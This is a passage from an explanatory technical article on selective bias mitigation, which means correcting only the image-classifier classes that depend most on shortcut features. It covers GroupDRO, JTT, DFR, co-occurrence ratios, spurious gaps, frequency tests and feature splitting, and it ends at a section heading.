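# Selective bias mitigation: correcting only the classes that depend most on shortcuts

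## Shortcuts, classes and the idea of selective mitigation

Selective bias mitigation is a strategy for correcting classifiers, the models that assign images or texts to classes (also called categories). A classifier may recognise one class by the object itself and another by whatever usually surrounds the object. A developer using this strategy ranks the classes by how much they depend on misleading evidence, such as these surroundings, and corrects only those that depend on it most. The strategy has no founding paper, and most relevant studies test one part of it.

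*Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) uses skis to show how the problem arises. In COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday photographs with 171 categories, skis appear with a person in 2,209 images and without one in 29. Because almost 99% of the ski photographs include a person, a model can improve its training score by treating the absence of a person as evidence against a ski. Singh and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the collection and tested it on the 20 categories with the strongest dependence of this kind. Its mean average precision (mAP) was 66.2 when the category that usually appears alongside was in the picture and 24.5 when it was not. To calculate mAP, the tester ranks the images for each class by the classifier's confidence, scores how close to the top the images containing the object come, and averages the scores across classes.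 A perfect ranking scores 100.

The person in these photographs is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model will be used. The shape of the ski is a core feature, meaning it is part of what the label means. Whether a feature is core or a shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of water behind a bird, which is relevant if the label names the habitat but not if it names the kind of bird. Not every shortcut needs to be removed completely. A person on a slope is decent evidence for a ski, and Singh and colleagues wanted the model to keep using that evidence in photographs where a person is present.

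Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises average error over the training set, an objective that does not favour the core feature. Networks also tend to learn the shortcut first if it is easier. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a small two-layer network with a simple shortcut and a harder core feature (whether two inputs differ). The network learned the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and the growing shortcut then hindered learning of the core feature. Accuracy tended to 100% where the shortcut agreed with the label and to zero where it did not. The full proof requires an almost perfect correlation between the shortcut and the label. For weaker correlations, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature without forgetting the shortcut.

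### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy hides this kind of failure because the photographs that expose it are rare. Researchers therefore divide the data into groups of examples that share both a class and a shortcut value. A classifier that only decides whether a photograph shows a ski has four such groups. The figures in this table are invented.

| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
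|---|---|---|---|
| Ski, person | 480 | 456 | 95% |
| Ski, no person | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| No ski, person | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| No ski, no person | 400 | 392 | 98% |
| All | 1,000 | 934 | 93.4% |

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, here 30%. Classifying every photograph in that group correctly would raise the average accuracy by only 1.4 points. The problem is also hard to see in the class accuracy. The classifier is right on 462 of the 500 ski photographs, or 92.4%, compared with 94.4% for the photographs without a ski. Finding out which classes depend on a shortcut therefore requires measuring accuracy separately for the groups within each class.

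Worst-group accuracy is usually tested on Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built this dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing photographs of birds on land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

### Three standard corrections

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, trains a model to minimise the loss of its worst-performing group rather than the average loss over all examples. Loss is a numerical penalty for wrong or unsure answers. GroupDRO minimises max_g L_g(θ), where θ is the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a fixed step size, rescales all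 the weights to sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. The 29 lone skis would gain weight as long as the model kept misclassifying them.

GroupDRO needs a group label on every training example and strong regularisation, meaning limits that stop the network from memorising its training data. Without regularisation, a large network drives the training loss of every group close to zero, leaving no worst group to prioritise. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with both GroupDRO and standard training. When they added a strong penalty on large weights, GroupDRO reached 86.7% and standard training 37.8%.

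*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) removes the need for group labels on the training set. Its method, JTT, trains an ordinary model for a limited time, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and then trains a second model on the same data with each of those examples repeated λ times. If the first model missed 20 of the 29 lone skis and λ were 50, the second training set would hold 1,000 copies of them. JTT relies on the first model learning the shortcut before the core feature, so that its mistakes are mainly on examples where the shortcut fails. This was only partly true on Waterbirds. The error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it. Roughly half of the set was waterbirds on water. The shortcut works for these birds, but they were probably included because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them from the error set lowered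 worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. JTT still needs group labels on a small validation set to choose its settings. When the settings were chosen for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5%.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the core features too. Their ordinary Waterbirds model reached 73.8% accuracy on its worst group, but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The fault seemed to lie in how the last layer weighs the features, so their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), uses last-layer retraining. It freezes all the earlier layers and replaces the final linear layer with a new one, fitted on a small set in which every group has the same size. This set contains the whole smallest group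 and an equal number of examples from each of the others, so the ski photographs in COCO-Stuff would yield 29 for each of the four groups, 116 in all.

DFR can only reweight the features that the frozen layers produce. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, found that a single feature often carries both core and shortcut information, so the new layer cannot keep the core information without some of the shortcut information. They used images that join a handwritten digit (the shortcut) to a small photograph (the core). By their measure, the core accounted for 69.9% of the influence on the prediction after standard training and 81.6% after DFR, compared with 95.6% in a model trained on data without the correlation.

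These corrections are four to seven years old, but recent papers still use them as baselines, including *Let Samples Speak* (2025), *SAGE* (2026) and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). Their reported results vary between papers. *SAGE* lists JTT at 86.7% and DFR at 92.9% on Waterbirds, the same figures as in the original papers. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reran the methods with the same optimiser for all and got lower results, though still well above the 74.1% from standard training.

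| Correction | What it changes | Where it needs group labels | Waterbirds worst group, original paper | Waterbirds worst group, Alavi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | The training objective | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| JTT | How often each example appears | Validation set | 86.7% | 80.6% |
| DFR | The last layer | A small balanced set | 92.9% | 92.2% |

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, re-tested GroupDRO and DFR under harder conditions, with little data and very strong shortcuts. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better under these conditions. The validation sets contained too few minority examples to choose settings reliably.

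### Selecting classes

None of these corrections singles out a class. GroupDRO weights every group, JTT repeats errors from any class, and DFR refits the last layer for all labels at once. Selective mitigation puts a choice of classes in front of the correction:

1. Score every class. The developer computes a dependence score, which is any number for how much the model's recognition of the class rests on a shortcut.
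2. Rank the classes by that score.
3. Choose the top K. These are the treated classes, and the rest are untreated.
4. Correct shortcut use in the treated classes.
5. Re-test all classes, the untreated ones included.

Singh and colleagues carried out nearly the whole procedure. They scored each category by comparing the classifier's confidence with and without a given companion category, and kept the 20 most dependent pairs. The pairs are directional, so "ski" can depend on "person" without the reverse being true. They then continued training with a modified loss that applied only to those pairs, and tested 60 object categories outside the list, where the score dropped by 0.2 mAP. This check matters because all the classes share one network, so a correction aimed at "ski" can shift features that an untreated class relies on.

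Their images can have several labels at once, and their results are in mAP, so they aren't directly comparable with the worst-group accuracies above. Waterbirds has only two classes, so there is almost nothing to select. Much of what researchers know about corrections therefore comes from benchmarks that offer little choice of which classes to correct.

### Selecting examples, layers or shortcuts

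Some other methods select individual examples instead of classes, and a result about one kind of selection may not hold for another. Selecting by class picks "ski" and leaves a class such as "zebra" alone, whereas selecting by example would pick the 29 lone skis along with difficult photographs from any other class. JTT selects by example. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) does too. It scores the difficulty of core and shortcut features separately for each example, then runs standard training on the chosen examples, which can be as little as 10% of the data.

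A developer can also choose which part of the network to change. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained one block of layers at a time and froze the rest. Retraining the last layer worked best for Waterbirds and CelebA, while retraining the first block worked best for corrupted images. DFR also selects by layer, but it affects every class.

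Selection by shortcut would take one shortcut, such as "person", and weaken its influence on every class it affects, including "skateboard", "remote" and "ski". Alavi edits a suspected shortcut in the image, for instance by swapping the background, measures how much the model's output changes, and removes the shortcuts with the largest effect first. A developer who selects by shortcut has to account for the Whac-a-Mole effect, in which removing one shortcut increases the errors caused by another.

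In practice, mitigation can select by both class and image. Singh and colleagues first select classes, and the better of their two methods then treats images in those classes differently if the companion is absent.

### Why select, and what stays biased

One reason to correct only some classes is to reduce the work of preparing data. A correction may need group labels, new photographs or edited images for every class it covers, and preparing these for 20 classes takes less work than for 171. Whether training also takes less compute depends on the method.

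The other reason to correct selectively is that corrections tend to lower performance on images where the shortcut works. In the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 91.4%, but average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Singh and colleagues tried a cruder remedy as a baseline, counting the loss ten times whenever one of the biased categories appeared without its companion. The score on such images rose from 24.5 to 30.4 mAP, but on images with the companion it fell from 66.2 to 60.8. A class that never depended on a shortcut would presumably suffer a similar loss with no gain in return, though this is an inference, because the losses in that experiment were in the treated classes themselves.

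The main worry about selective mitigation is that it leaves some shortcuts in place. With K set at 20, the class ranked 21st keeps its shortcut, and the ranking misses any shortcut that the score doesn't detect. Singh and colleagues chose 20 because they found it sufficient for the datasets they studied. They re-tested only 60 of the 151 classes they left untreated. A stable score on those 60 suggests that the correction had few side effects, but the score could also be stable if those classes still relied on the same shortcuts as before.

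## How to measure how much a class depends on a shortcut

Selective mitigation corrects the wrong classes if the dependence score is poor. Researchers have measured this dependence in at least three ways. The co-occurrence ratio compares the classifier's confidence with and without a companion object. The spurious gap compares its accuracy on typical and unusual photographs of the same class. The frequency test checks whether the classifier still recognises a class when most of the image information is removed.

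### The co-occurrence ratio

Singh and colleagues chose their 20 pairs with a ratio. For a class b, such as "ski", and a category z that often appears with it, the ratio is

bias(b, z) = (mean p(b) in images with b and z) / (mean p(b) in images with b but without z)

Here p(b) is the probability the classifier assigns to b. Every image in both averages contains b, so a classifier that ignored the companion would have a ratio of about 1. A classifier that gave "ski" an average probability of 0.80 in ski images with a person and 0.35 in ski images without one would have a ratio of 0.80 / 0.35, or about 2.3. The measured ratio for skis and people in COCO-Stuff was 2.28.

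They trained an ordinary classifier on 80% of the COCO-Stuff training images and calculated the ratios on the other 20%. A companion counted only if it appeared in at least 20% of the images of the class. On DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs with attributes such as "denim" and "lace", they lowered this minimum to 10%. For each class, they kept only the companion with the highest ratio. The calculation needs no new annotation if every image already has labels for all the objects in it.

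### The spurious gap

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, has only one label per photograph, so it offers no companions to compare. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) instead sorts the photographs within each class by "spuriosity", the degree to which a photograph contains the shortcuts common in its class. For example, a photograph of an otter in rippling water has higher spuriosity than one of an otter on land. The spurious gap is the accuracy on the k photographs with the highest spuriosity minus the accuracy on the k with the lowest, where k is 10 out of 50 validation photographs per class.

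The sorting takes four steps:

1. Take a network that has gone through adversarial training, which means practice on images altered to fool it. People find the features of such a network easier to interpret.
2. For each class, pick the five features in the network's second-to-last layer that contribute most to the score of that class.
3. Show crowd workers the photographs that activate each feature most, with heatmaps, and ask whether the feature responds to the object itself or to something else. If most of them choose something else, the feature counts as spurious.
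4. Score every photograph by how strongly it activates the spurious features of its class.

The score in step 4 is

spuriosity(x, c) = (1/|S(c)|) × Σ (r_i(x) − μ_ic) / σ_ic

where S(c) is the set of spurious features for class c, the sum runs over the features i in that set, r_i(x) is the activation of feature i on photograph x, and μ_ic and σ_ic are the mean and standard deviation of that activation within the class. Suppose "otter" has two spurious features, water and reeds. In one photograph the water feature is 2 standard deviations above the class mean and the reeds feature is 1 above, so the spuriosity is 1.5. If the classifier then gets 9 of the 10 highest-ranked otters right and 6 of the 10 lowest-ranked, the gap is 30 points.

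The crowd workers found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues calculated the gaps of 89 models on these classes, and every model was less accurate on the low-spuriosity photographs, typically by 10 to 30 points. The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. This supports selective mitigation, which is only useful if some classes have larger gaps than others. Classes with large gaps in one model also tended to have large gaps in others, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This suggests that a ranking of classes made with one model is partly reusable for another.

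In 15.7% of the classes the average gap was negative, meaning the models did worse when the shortcut was present. On "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower on high-spuriosity photographs. The shortcut for this class is the body of a car, which is also a core feature of several car classes, so the models often chose one of those. The label is also debatable when both objects are in view. A developer who ranks classes from the largest gap down would put "car wheel" near the bottom and leave it untreated, although the shortcut strongly affects it.

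The method also gives no score to the 643 classes where the workers found no spurious feature. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search to cover more classes, and applies it to multimodal language models, which can answer questions about images. GPT-4 proposes objects that often appear with the target, and an object detector ranks the photographs by each proposed object. The model being tested then answers whether the target is present in the photographs at the top and bottom of each ranking. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, recognised objects from COCO 88.0% of the time with their strongest cue and 67.6% without it. For each class, *SpurLens* keeps the largest gap between recognition with and without a cue, from up to 32 candidates. Because the gaps are noisy, the largest is partly luck. To check for this, Hosseini and colleagues compared their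 gaps with a random baseline and reported that the differences are statistically significant.

### The frequency test

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, look for classes that a model can recognise from a small set of these frequencies. They call this set the dominant frequency map (DFM) of the class. They remove all other frequencies from the test images of the class and measure the true positive rate (TPR), the share of those images that the model still labels correctly. Class c counts as dependent on a shortcut if

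TPR_c(DFM) > t

where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model labels 33 of 50 filtered otter photographs correctly, the rate is 0.66, and "otter" counts as dependent at t = 0.6 but not at t = 0.7. The test needs class labels and the trained model, but no companion labels and no crowd workers.

Dominant frequency maps come from Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*. Their method removes one frequency at a time, records how much the loss on the class rises, and keeps the 5% of frequencies with the largest effect. This is slow, and it can miss frequencies that matter only in combination. The 2025 paper replaces it with a hierarchical search, which goes from coarse to fine:

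1. Cut the spectrum into large patches. For ImageNet these measure 56 by 56 frequencies, which gives a four-by-four grid.
2. Draw many random subsets, each containing 60% of the patches.
3. Filter a sample of training images so that only the frequencies in one subset remain, run the model on them, and record the loss for each class. Repeat for every subset.
4. Keep the subsets with the lowest loss for each class. A low loss means that those frequencies are enough for a confident, correct answer.
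5. Cut the surviving subsets into smaller patches and repeat from step 2. The ImageNet search has six stages and ends with patches of 2 by 2.
6. Use the best subset for each class in the final stage as its DFM.

Keeping 60% six times leaves 0.6⁶, or about 5% of the frequencies. The ImageNet search tries 5,500 subsets in all.

With the 18-layer network ResNet18, the search took 0.5 hours on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, while the older method took 7.5 hours. On ImageNet, the search took 220 hours, while the older method would have taken an estimated 8,500. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio extrapolated that estimate from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, assuming that the time grows in proportion to the number of classes.

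The hierarchical search also found more shortcuts. On the ten-class subset, it gave "airliner" a rate of 0.88 and "ox" 0.90, while the older method gave them 0.08 and 0.02. At a threshold of 0.6, the hierarchical search selected six of the ten classes and the older method selected two. A low score on this test can therefore simply mean that the search missed the right frequencies.

### What each score can detect

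| Score | What it needs | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence ratio | Labels for every object in each image | Companion objects and scenes that have labels | Textures, unlabelled objects |
| Spurious gap | One label per image, an adversarially trained network, people to check features | Visible features that this network relies on | Anything outside the five features checked per class |
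| Frequency test | One label per image, the trained model | Small sets of frequencies, mostly textures | Companions that no small set of frequencies captures |

*Spuriosity Rankings* and the 2025 frequency study both score ImageNet classes, but neither compares its list with the other's, so it is unclear how much the classes they would select overlap.

The frequency test also does not separate shortcuts from core features. In the 2023 study, ResNet18 recognised 80% of zebras from 5% of the frequencies, mainly because of their stripes. Stripes would normally count as a core feature because they are part of what "zebra" means, but Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues treat them as a shortcut because the model uses almost nothing else. It labelled a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra with high confidence. A developer still has to decide whether the texture is a legitimate reason for the label.

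The 2023 study also measured the false positive rate, which is how often images of other classes receive the label after the same filtering. One of its models recognised 98% of Siamese cats from filtered images, but it also labelled 55% of the other images as Siamese cats. The study interprets this as a shortcut, but it could also mean that the model defaults to "Siamese cat" when an image looks strange. The 2025 test uses only the true positive rate, so it would give this class a nearly perfect score either way.

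The co-occurrence ratio and the spurious gap are weak in a different way because they compare different photographs. Singh and colleagues noticed that skateboards without a person appear from more varied angles than skateboards with one, so some of the drop in confidence may come from the angle rather than the missing person. Editing the companion out of the same photograph, as Alavi does with backgrounds, avoids this problem but takes more work. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, first uses a quick statistical test to discard unlikely shortcuts, then generates edited examples only for the rest.

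A single number per class can also hide variation within the class. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) examined five image datasets, including faces and medical images. They found several shortcut patterns within the same dataset, each in a different part of the image and with its own error rate. An average over the whole dataset hid these patterns.

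### Small denominators and thresholds

A ratio can be large just because its denominator is tiny. A class whose average probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30 without its companion has a ratio of 3, while one that falls from 0.09 to 0.01 has a ratio of 9, even though the classifier hardly recognises the second class with or without its companion. "Hair drier" in COCO-Stuff is a similar case. Its ratio of 4.00 is the fourth highest on Singh and colleagues' list, but its average precision was only 6.2 with a towel in the picture and 1.5 without.

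The highest ratio on that list is 339.15, for "baseball glove" and "person". Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the average without a person must have been below 0.003. That average was also computed from very few photographs. The training set has 19 photographs of a baseball glove without a person, so a random 20% of it would contain about four. The minimum co-occurrence rate guarantees enough photographs with the companion, but stronger co-occurrence leaves fewer photographs without it, which are the ones used for the denominator.

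An inflated ratio affects selection only if it lifts a class over the cut-off, and "baseball glove" would probably have been selected anyway. A significance test can catch the doubtful cases. *UNMASK* measures how often the classifier wrongly assigns a label to texts that contain a suspicious word associated with it, then tests whether this rate is higher than the rate for texts that don't belong to the label and don't contain the word. If the rates are 20% and 10%, the ratio is 2. With 200 texts in the first group and 800 in the second, the difference is about 3.9 standard errors, which is strong evidence. With 5 and 20 texts, it is only about 0.6 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

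The frequency test instead depends heavily on the threshold t. The table shows how many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio would select at different values of t. ResNet18 and ResNet50 are convolutional networks, ViT-B is a vision transformer, and CCT combines the two designs.

| Model | t = 0.1 | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 343 | 116 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
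| ResNet50 | 421 | 149 | 33 | 5 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 183 | 54 | 7 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 408 | 142 | 34 | 3 |

The share of frequencies left in the image matters just as much. For ResNet18 at t = 0.5, the test selects 22 classes when 5% of the frequencies remain, 111 at 8% and 642 at 22%. At 22% the filtered images look almost the same as the originals, so recognising them is weak evidence of a shortcut. Choosing a fixed number of classes, as Singh and colleagues did, keeps the workload predictable, but the last class chosen may be barely more dependent on shortcuts than the first one left out.

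### How stable the rankings are

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the method of Singh and colleagues from scratch and ranked the classes again. On COCO-Stuff, 18 of their top 20 categories matched the original list. Two random selections of 20 would share about five, because the original authors had considered only the 80 object categories and left out scenery such as "road" and "snow". (Kim and colleagues also corrected the number of training photographs that show skis with a person, from 2,209 to 2,180.)

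The two classes that dropped out were "microwave" and "tennis racket". The ratio for "tennis racket" fell from 4.15, the third highest on the original list, to 1.26. Its denominator was probably calculated from about five photographs. Many classes near the cut-off also had similar ratios. Half of the new list fell between 1.73 and 1.97, so small differences between two training runs can change which classes receive the correction.

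Five of the 18 matching categories had a different shortcut in the new ranking. Skis, for example, were now paired with snow instead of a person, though the two ratios were almost equal at 2.22 and 2.21. A correction based on the new ranking would therefore target photographs of skis without snow rather than photographs of skis without a person.

The match was much weaker on DeepFashion, where only 10 of the 20 pairs agreed, even after both teams had removed unsuitable pairs by hand. Kim and colleagues point out that some variation is expected because the ratio is calculated from a trained model's probabilities, which differ from model to model. The variation was probably greater on DeepFashion because there are 250 attributes for only 20 places and the classifier was poor at recognising the selected ones. In the original study, the correct attribute was among the classifier's top three guesses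 only 17.8% of the time with the companion and 4.9% without it. Ratios between such low accuracies are likely to be noisy. Ten matches is still far more than the one or two expected by chance, but half of the pairs chosen for correction would differ between the two studies.

On COCO-Stuff, the rebuilt classifier's score dropped slightly more without the companion on the new list (from 63.7 to 20.6 mAP) than on the original list (from 65.0 to 23.9), so the new list is not necessarily worse. Kim and colleagues still used the original list for the rest of their experiments.

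Nobody has repeated the spurious gap study in the same way, and its gaps are imprecise because the samples are small. With ten photographs at each end, one photograph changes the gap for a class by ten points. In the otter example, with 9 and 6 correct answers, the standard error of the gap is about 18 points. Averaging over 89 models does not remove this uncertainty, because all of them were tested on the same 20 photographs per class. Some of the agreement between models may come from which photographs happened to be difficult. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues say that their results hold for other values of k, the number of photographs at each end, so this is less likely to explain all of the agreement.

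The frequency search uses random sampling, so Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio ran it three times on ImageNet. The search found weak shortcuts consistently but sometimes missed strong ones. On CIFAR-10, five runs chose different frequencies for "airplane", but these produced similar stripes in the filtered images. The map can change from run to run even when the visual pattern stays much the same.

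### Dependence and harm

Depending on a shortcut doesn't always make a class less accurate on new data. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio compared shortcut-dependent classes with the others on several test sets that differ from the training data. The dependent classes did better on ImageNet-v2, which contains newer photographs collected in the same way, on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and weather effects, and under adversarial attacks. They did worse on ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings and toys, and about the same as the other classes on a set of sketches. This is probably because most of these shortcuts are textures, which survive moderate noise and blur but not a change of artistic style.

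This does not prove that the shortcuts helped, because the dependent classes were also more accurate on the ordinary test set and may just be easier. A distinctive texture would raise both the frequency score and the accuracy. It is fairer to compare how much accuracy each group loses when the images change. In an analysis with the larger maps, which keep 22% of the frequencies, the dependent classes lost more than the others on both ImageNet-R and the sketches.

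CCT had the most shortcut-dependent classes of the four models, but it scored higher than ResNet50 on ImageNet-C (57.7% versus 48.9%). The two were almost equal on ordinary ImageNet images. The study suggests that CCT learned other features alongside the shortcuts. But the two models also differ in design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of shortcuts.

The 2023 study warns that good results on a shifted test set can be misleading if the shortcut is still present. It tested models on art, toys and sculptures of related objects, such as fishing vessels for a model that had learned "container ship". ResNet18 recognised 43% of the fishing vessels, above its average of 37%, which the study attributes to similar textures. It recognised only 3% of the horses, which stood in for zebras. The horse result is harder to interpret because the test counts a horse as correct only if the model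 labels it a zebra, and it is reasonable for the model not to.

The harm a shortcut causes also depends on how often it fails in practice. "Baseball glove" has the highest ratio on the COCO-Stuff list, and "cup", whose companion is "dining table", has the lowest, at 1.76. But only 9 of the 829 test photographs of baseball gloves have no person in them, while 1,514 of the 2,963 photographs of cups have no dining table. The average precision for cups fell from 68.1 with a table to 33.0 without one. For baseball gloves it fell further, from 91.0 to 12.3, but part of that fall may come from the small sample, because with only nine correct answers among nearly 40,000 images, a few confident false positives are enough to lower the score sharply. A developer who expects photographs like those in COCO-Stuff would probably gain more by treating "cup" first. A sports shop that photographs its gloves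 on a shelf would do better to start with "baseball glove".

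## Methods that correct only the selected classes

Four studies tried to correct shortcuts in a chosen set of classes and measured the result. Singh and colleagues treated their 20 selected categories, and Wang, Moayeri and colleagues treated the 357 ImageNet classes where they had found a spurious feature. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) treated 233 ImageNet classes without retraining the network. *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) planted a shortcut in a single class and then tried to remove it. The other three studies date from 2020 to 2022 and tested networks that are old by current standards.

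All four methods corrected only some classes for reasons other than saving computation. Singh and colleagues expected only a few categories to suffer from this bias. The two ImageNet teams corrected every class in which their search had found a suitable shortcut, and Zhang and colleagues had only one damaged class to repair.

| Study | Treated classes | What the correction changes | Main error it targets |
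|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 20 of 171 | The whole network | Missing an object whose companion is absent |
| Wang, Moayeri and colleagues | 357 of 1,000 | The last layer | Missing an object in an unusual setting |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 233 of 1,000 | The class score, after training | Reporting an object that is not there |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 of 10 | The whole network | Reacting to a meaningless marker |

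### Penalising overlapping activation maps

Singh and colleagues tried two corrections, both starting from an ordinary classifier already trained on all 171 categories. One uses class activation maps (CAMs), heatmaps of the image regions that raise a class's score. The last convolutional layer produces a small grid of values for each feature. To make the map for "ski", the method multiplies each grid by the weight the final layer gives that feature for "ski", then adds the results. If the maps for "ski" and "person" are bright in the same places, the network is probably using the person to recognise the ski.

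The correction penalises this overlap in every training photograph that shows both a selected class b and its companion c:

L_O = Σ CAM(b) ⊙ CAM(c)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two maps cell by cell. Suppose a photograph has two cells, one covering the skier's body and one covering the skis. The "person" map has the values 0.9 and 0.1. If the "ski" map has the values 0.8 and 0.2, the overlap is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If training changes the "ski" map to 0.2 and 0.8, the overlap falls to 0.26.

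The network could also reduce the overlap by moving the maps to irrelevant parts of the picture. A second term therefore penalises any difference from the maps of the ordinary classifier, CAM_pre:

L_R = Σ |CAM_pre(b) − CAM(b)| + |CAM_pre(c) − CAM(c)|

The full loss is 0.1 × L_O + 0.01 × L_R + L_BCE, where L_BCE is the ordinary classification loss over all categories. The untreated categories contribute only to L_BCE.

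The two penalties conflict because the original "ski" map relies on the person. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt the method, a weight of 0.01 on L_R let the maps shrink to small spots far from the objects, and the score without the companion rose by only 0.7 mAP. With a weight of 0.1, that score rose by 3.0 mAP, and much larger weights made the correction less effective.

In the original study, the overlap penalty raised the score on images without the companion from 24.5 to 26.4 mAP and lowered the score on images with it from 66.2 to 64.9. Without their companion, 18 of the 20 classes improved, mostly by less than 3 points. The losses were larger in a few classes. The score for spoons photographed with a bowl fell from 42.7 to 35.9, and the score for cups with a dining table fell from 68.1 to 63.0. Singh and colleagues suggest that the penalty stops the network from using helpful surroundings.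 For example, a bowl is reasonable evidence that the object beside it is a spoon.

### Feature splitting

Their other correction, feature splitting, leaves photographs with the companion alone and changes how the network learns from photographs without it:

1. Divide the features that enter the final layer into two halves, x_o and x_s. The scores are then ŷ = W_oᵀx_o + W_sᵀx_s, where W_o and W_s are the matching halves of the final layer's weights.
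2. When a training photograph shows a selected class without its companion, replace x_s with its average over the last ten batches and leave W_s unchanged. The network can then learn from this photograph only through x_o.
3. Give such photographs a larger weight in the loss.
4. Train on all other photographs as usual, with both halves.
5. At test time, use both halves for every photograph.

The weight in step 3 is

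α = √(training images with the companion / training images without it)

For skis this gives √(2,209 / 29) = √76.2, or about 8.7. The 2,209 is probably the total number of ski photographs, since it equals 2,180 plus 29, but the corrected count of 2,180 also gives 8.7. Together, the 29 photographs of skis without a person count as much as about 250 ordinary photographs. Without the square root, each would count about 76 times, and together they would count as much as all the ski photographs with a person.

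On COCO-Stuff, the method sets a minimum of 3 for the weight α. Kim and colleagues found that the formula gives a lower value for 13 of the 20 classes. Cups, for example, appear in 3,186 training photographs with a dining table and 3,140 without one, so the formula gives a weight of about 1.0, which the method raises to 3.

Feature splitting raised mAP without the companion from 24.5 to 28.8, while mAP with it fell slightly, from 66.2 to 66.0. These are averages, and the results differ greatly between classes. This table gives the scores without the companion before and after feature splitting, in the original study and in the reproduction.

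| Class | Training photographs of the class without its companion | Singh and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball glove | 1% | 12.3 → 34.0 | 2.2 → 31.7 |
| Skis | 1% | 2.8 → 27.0 | 5.4 → 26.8 |
| Skateboard | 2% | 14.8 → 34.4 | 21.1 → 42.0 |
| Bus | 18% | 40.7 → 43.9 | 41.0 → 43.3 |
| Remote | 31% | 23.7 → 21.2 | 22.2 → 20.4 |
| Cup | 50% | 33.0 → 27.4 | 29.5 → 23.2 |
| Clock | 55% | 49.6 → 45.5 | 49.4 → 43.6 |

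Baseball gloves, skis and skateboards account for about three quarters of the average gain in the original study. The other 17 classes gained only 1.2 points on average. The test set has only 42 photographs of these three classes without a person, so the average gain depends on few images, although the reproduction found gains of similar size on the same images.

The same six classes had the largest gains in both studies. All are sports equipment, and less than 4% of their training photographs lack a person. Six other classes got worse in both studies: cup, potted plant, spoon, clock, remote and toaster. In each of these, at least 30% of the training photographs lack the companion. The network already had plenty of such examples, so giving them extra weight probably helped little, and learning from them with only half its features probably hurt. Consistent with this, Singh and colleagues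 kept the number of training photographs fixed and found that both of their corrections helped more when 5% lacked the companion than when 25% did.

The co-occurrence ratio identifies classes that the classifier predicts less confidently when their companion is absent, but feature splitting seems to help mainly when photographs without the companion are also rare. Feature splitting made results worse for "cup", an attractive class to correct because cups without a table are common in the test set. A developer would need to choose a correction that suits each class or leave that class out.

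The effect outside the selected classes was small. Besides the 0.2-point drop on the 60 other object categories, the score over all 171 categories fell from 57.2 to 57.0 with the overlap penalty and to 57.1 with feature splitting.

### What the reproduction confirmed

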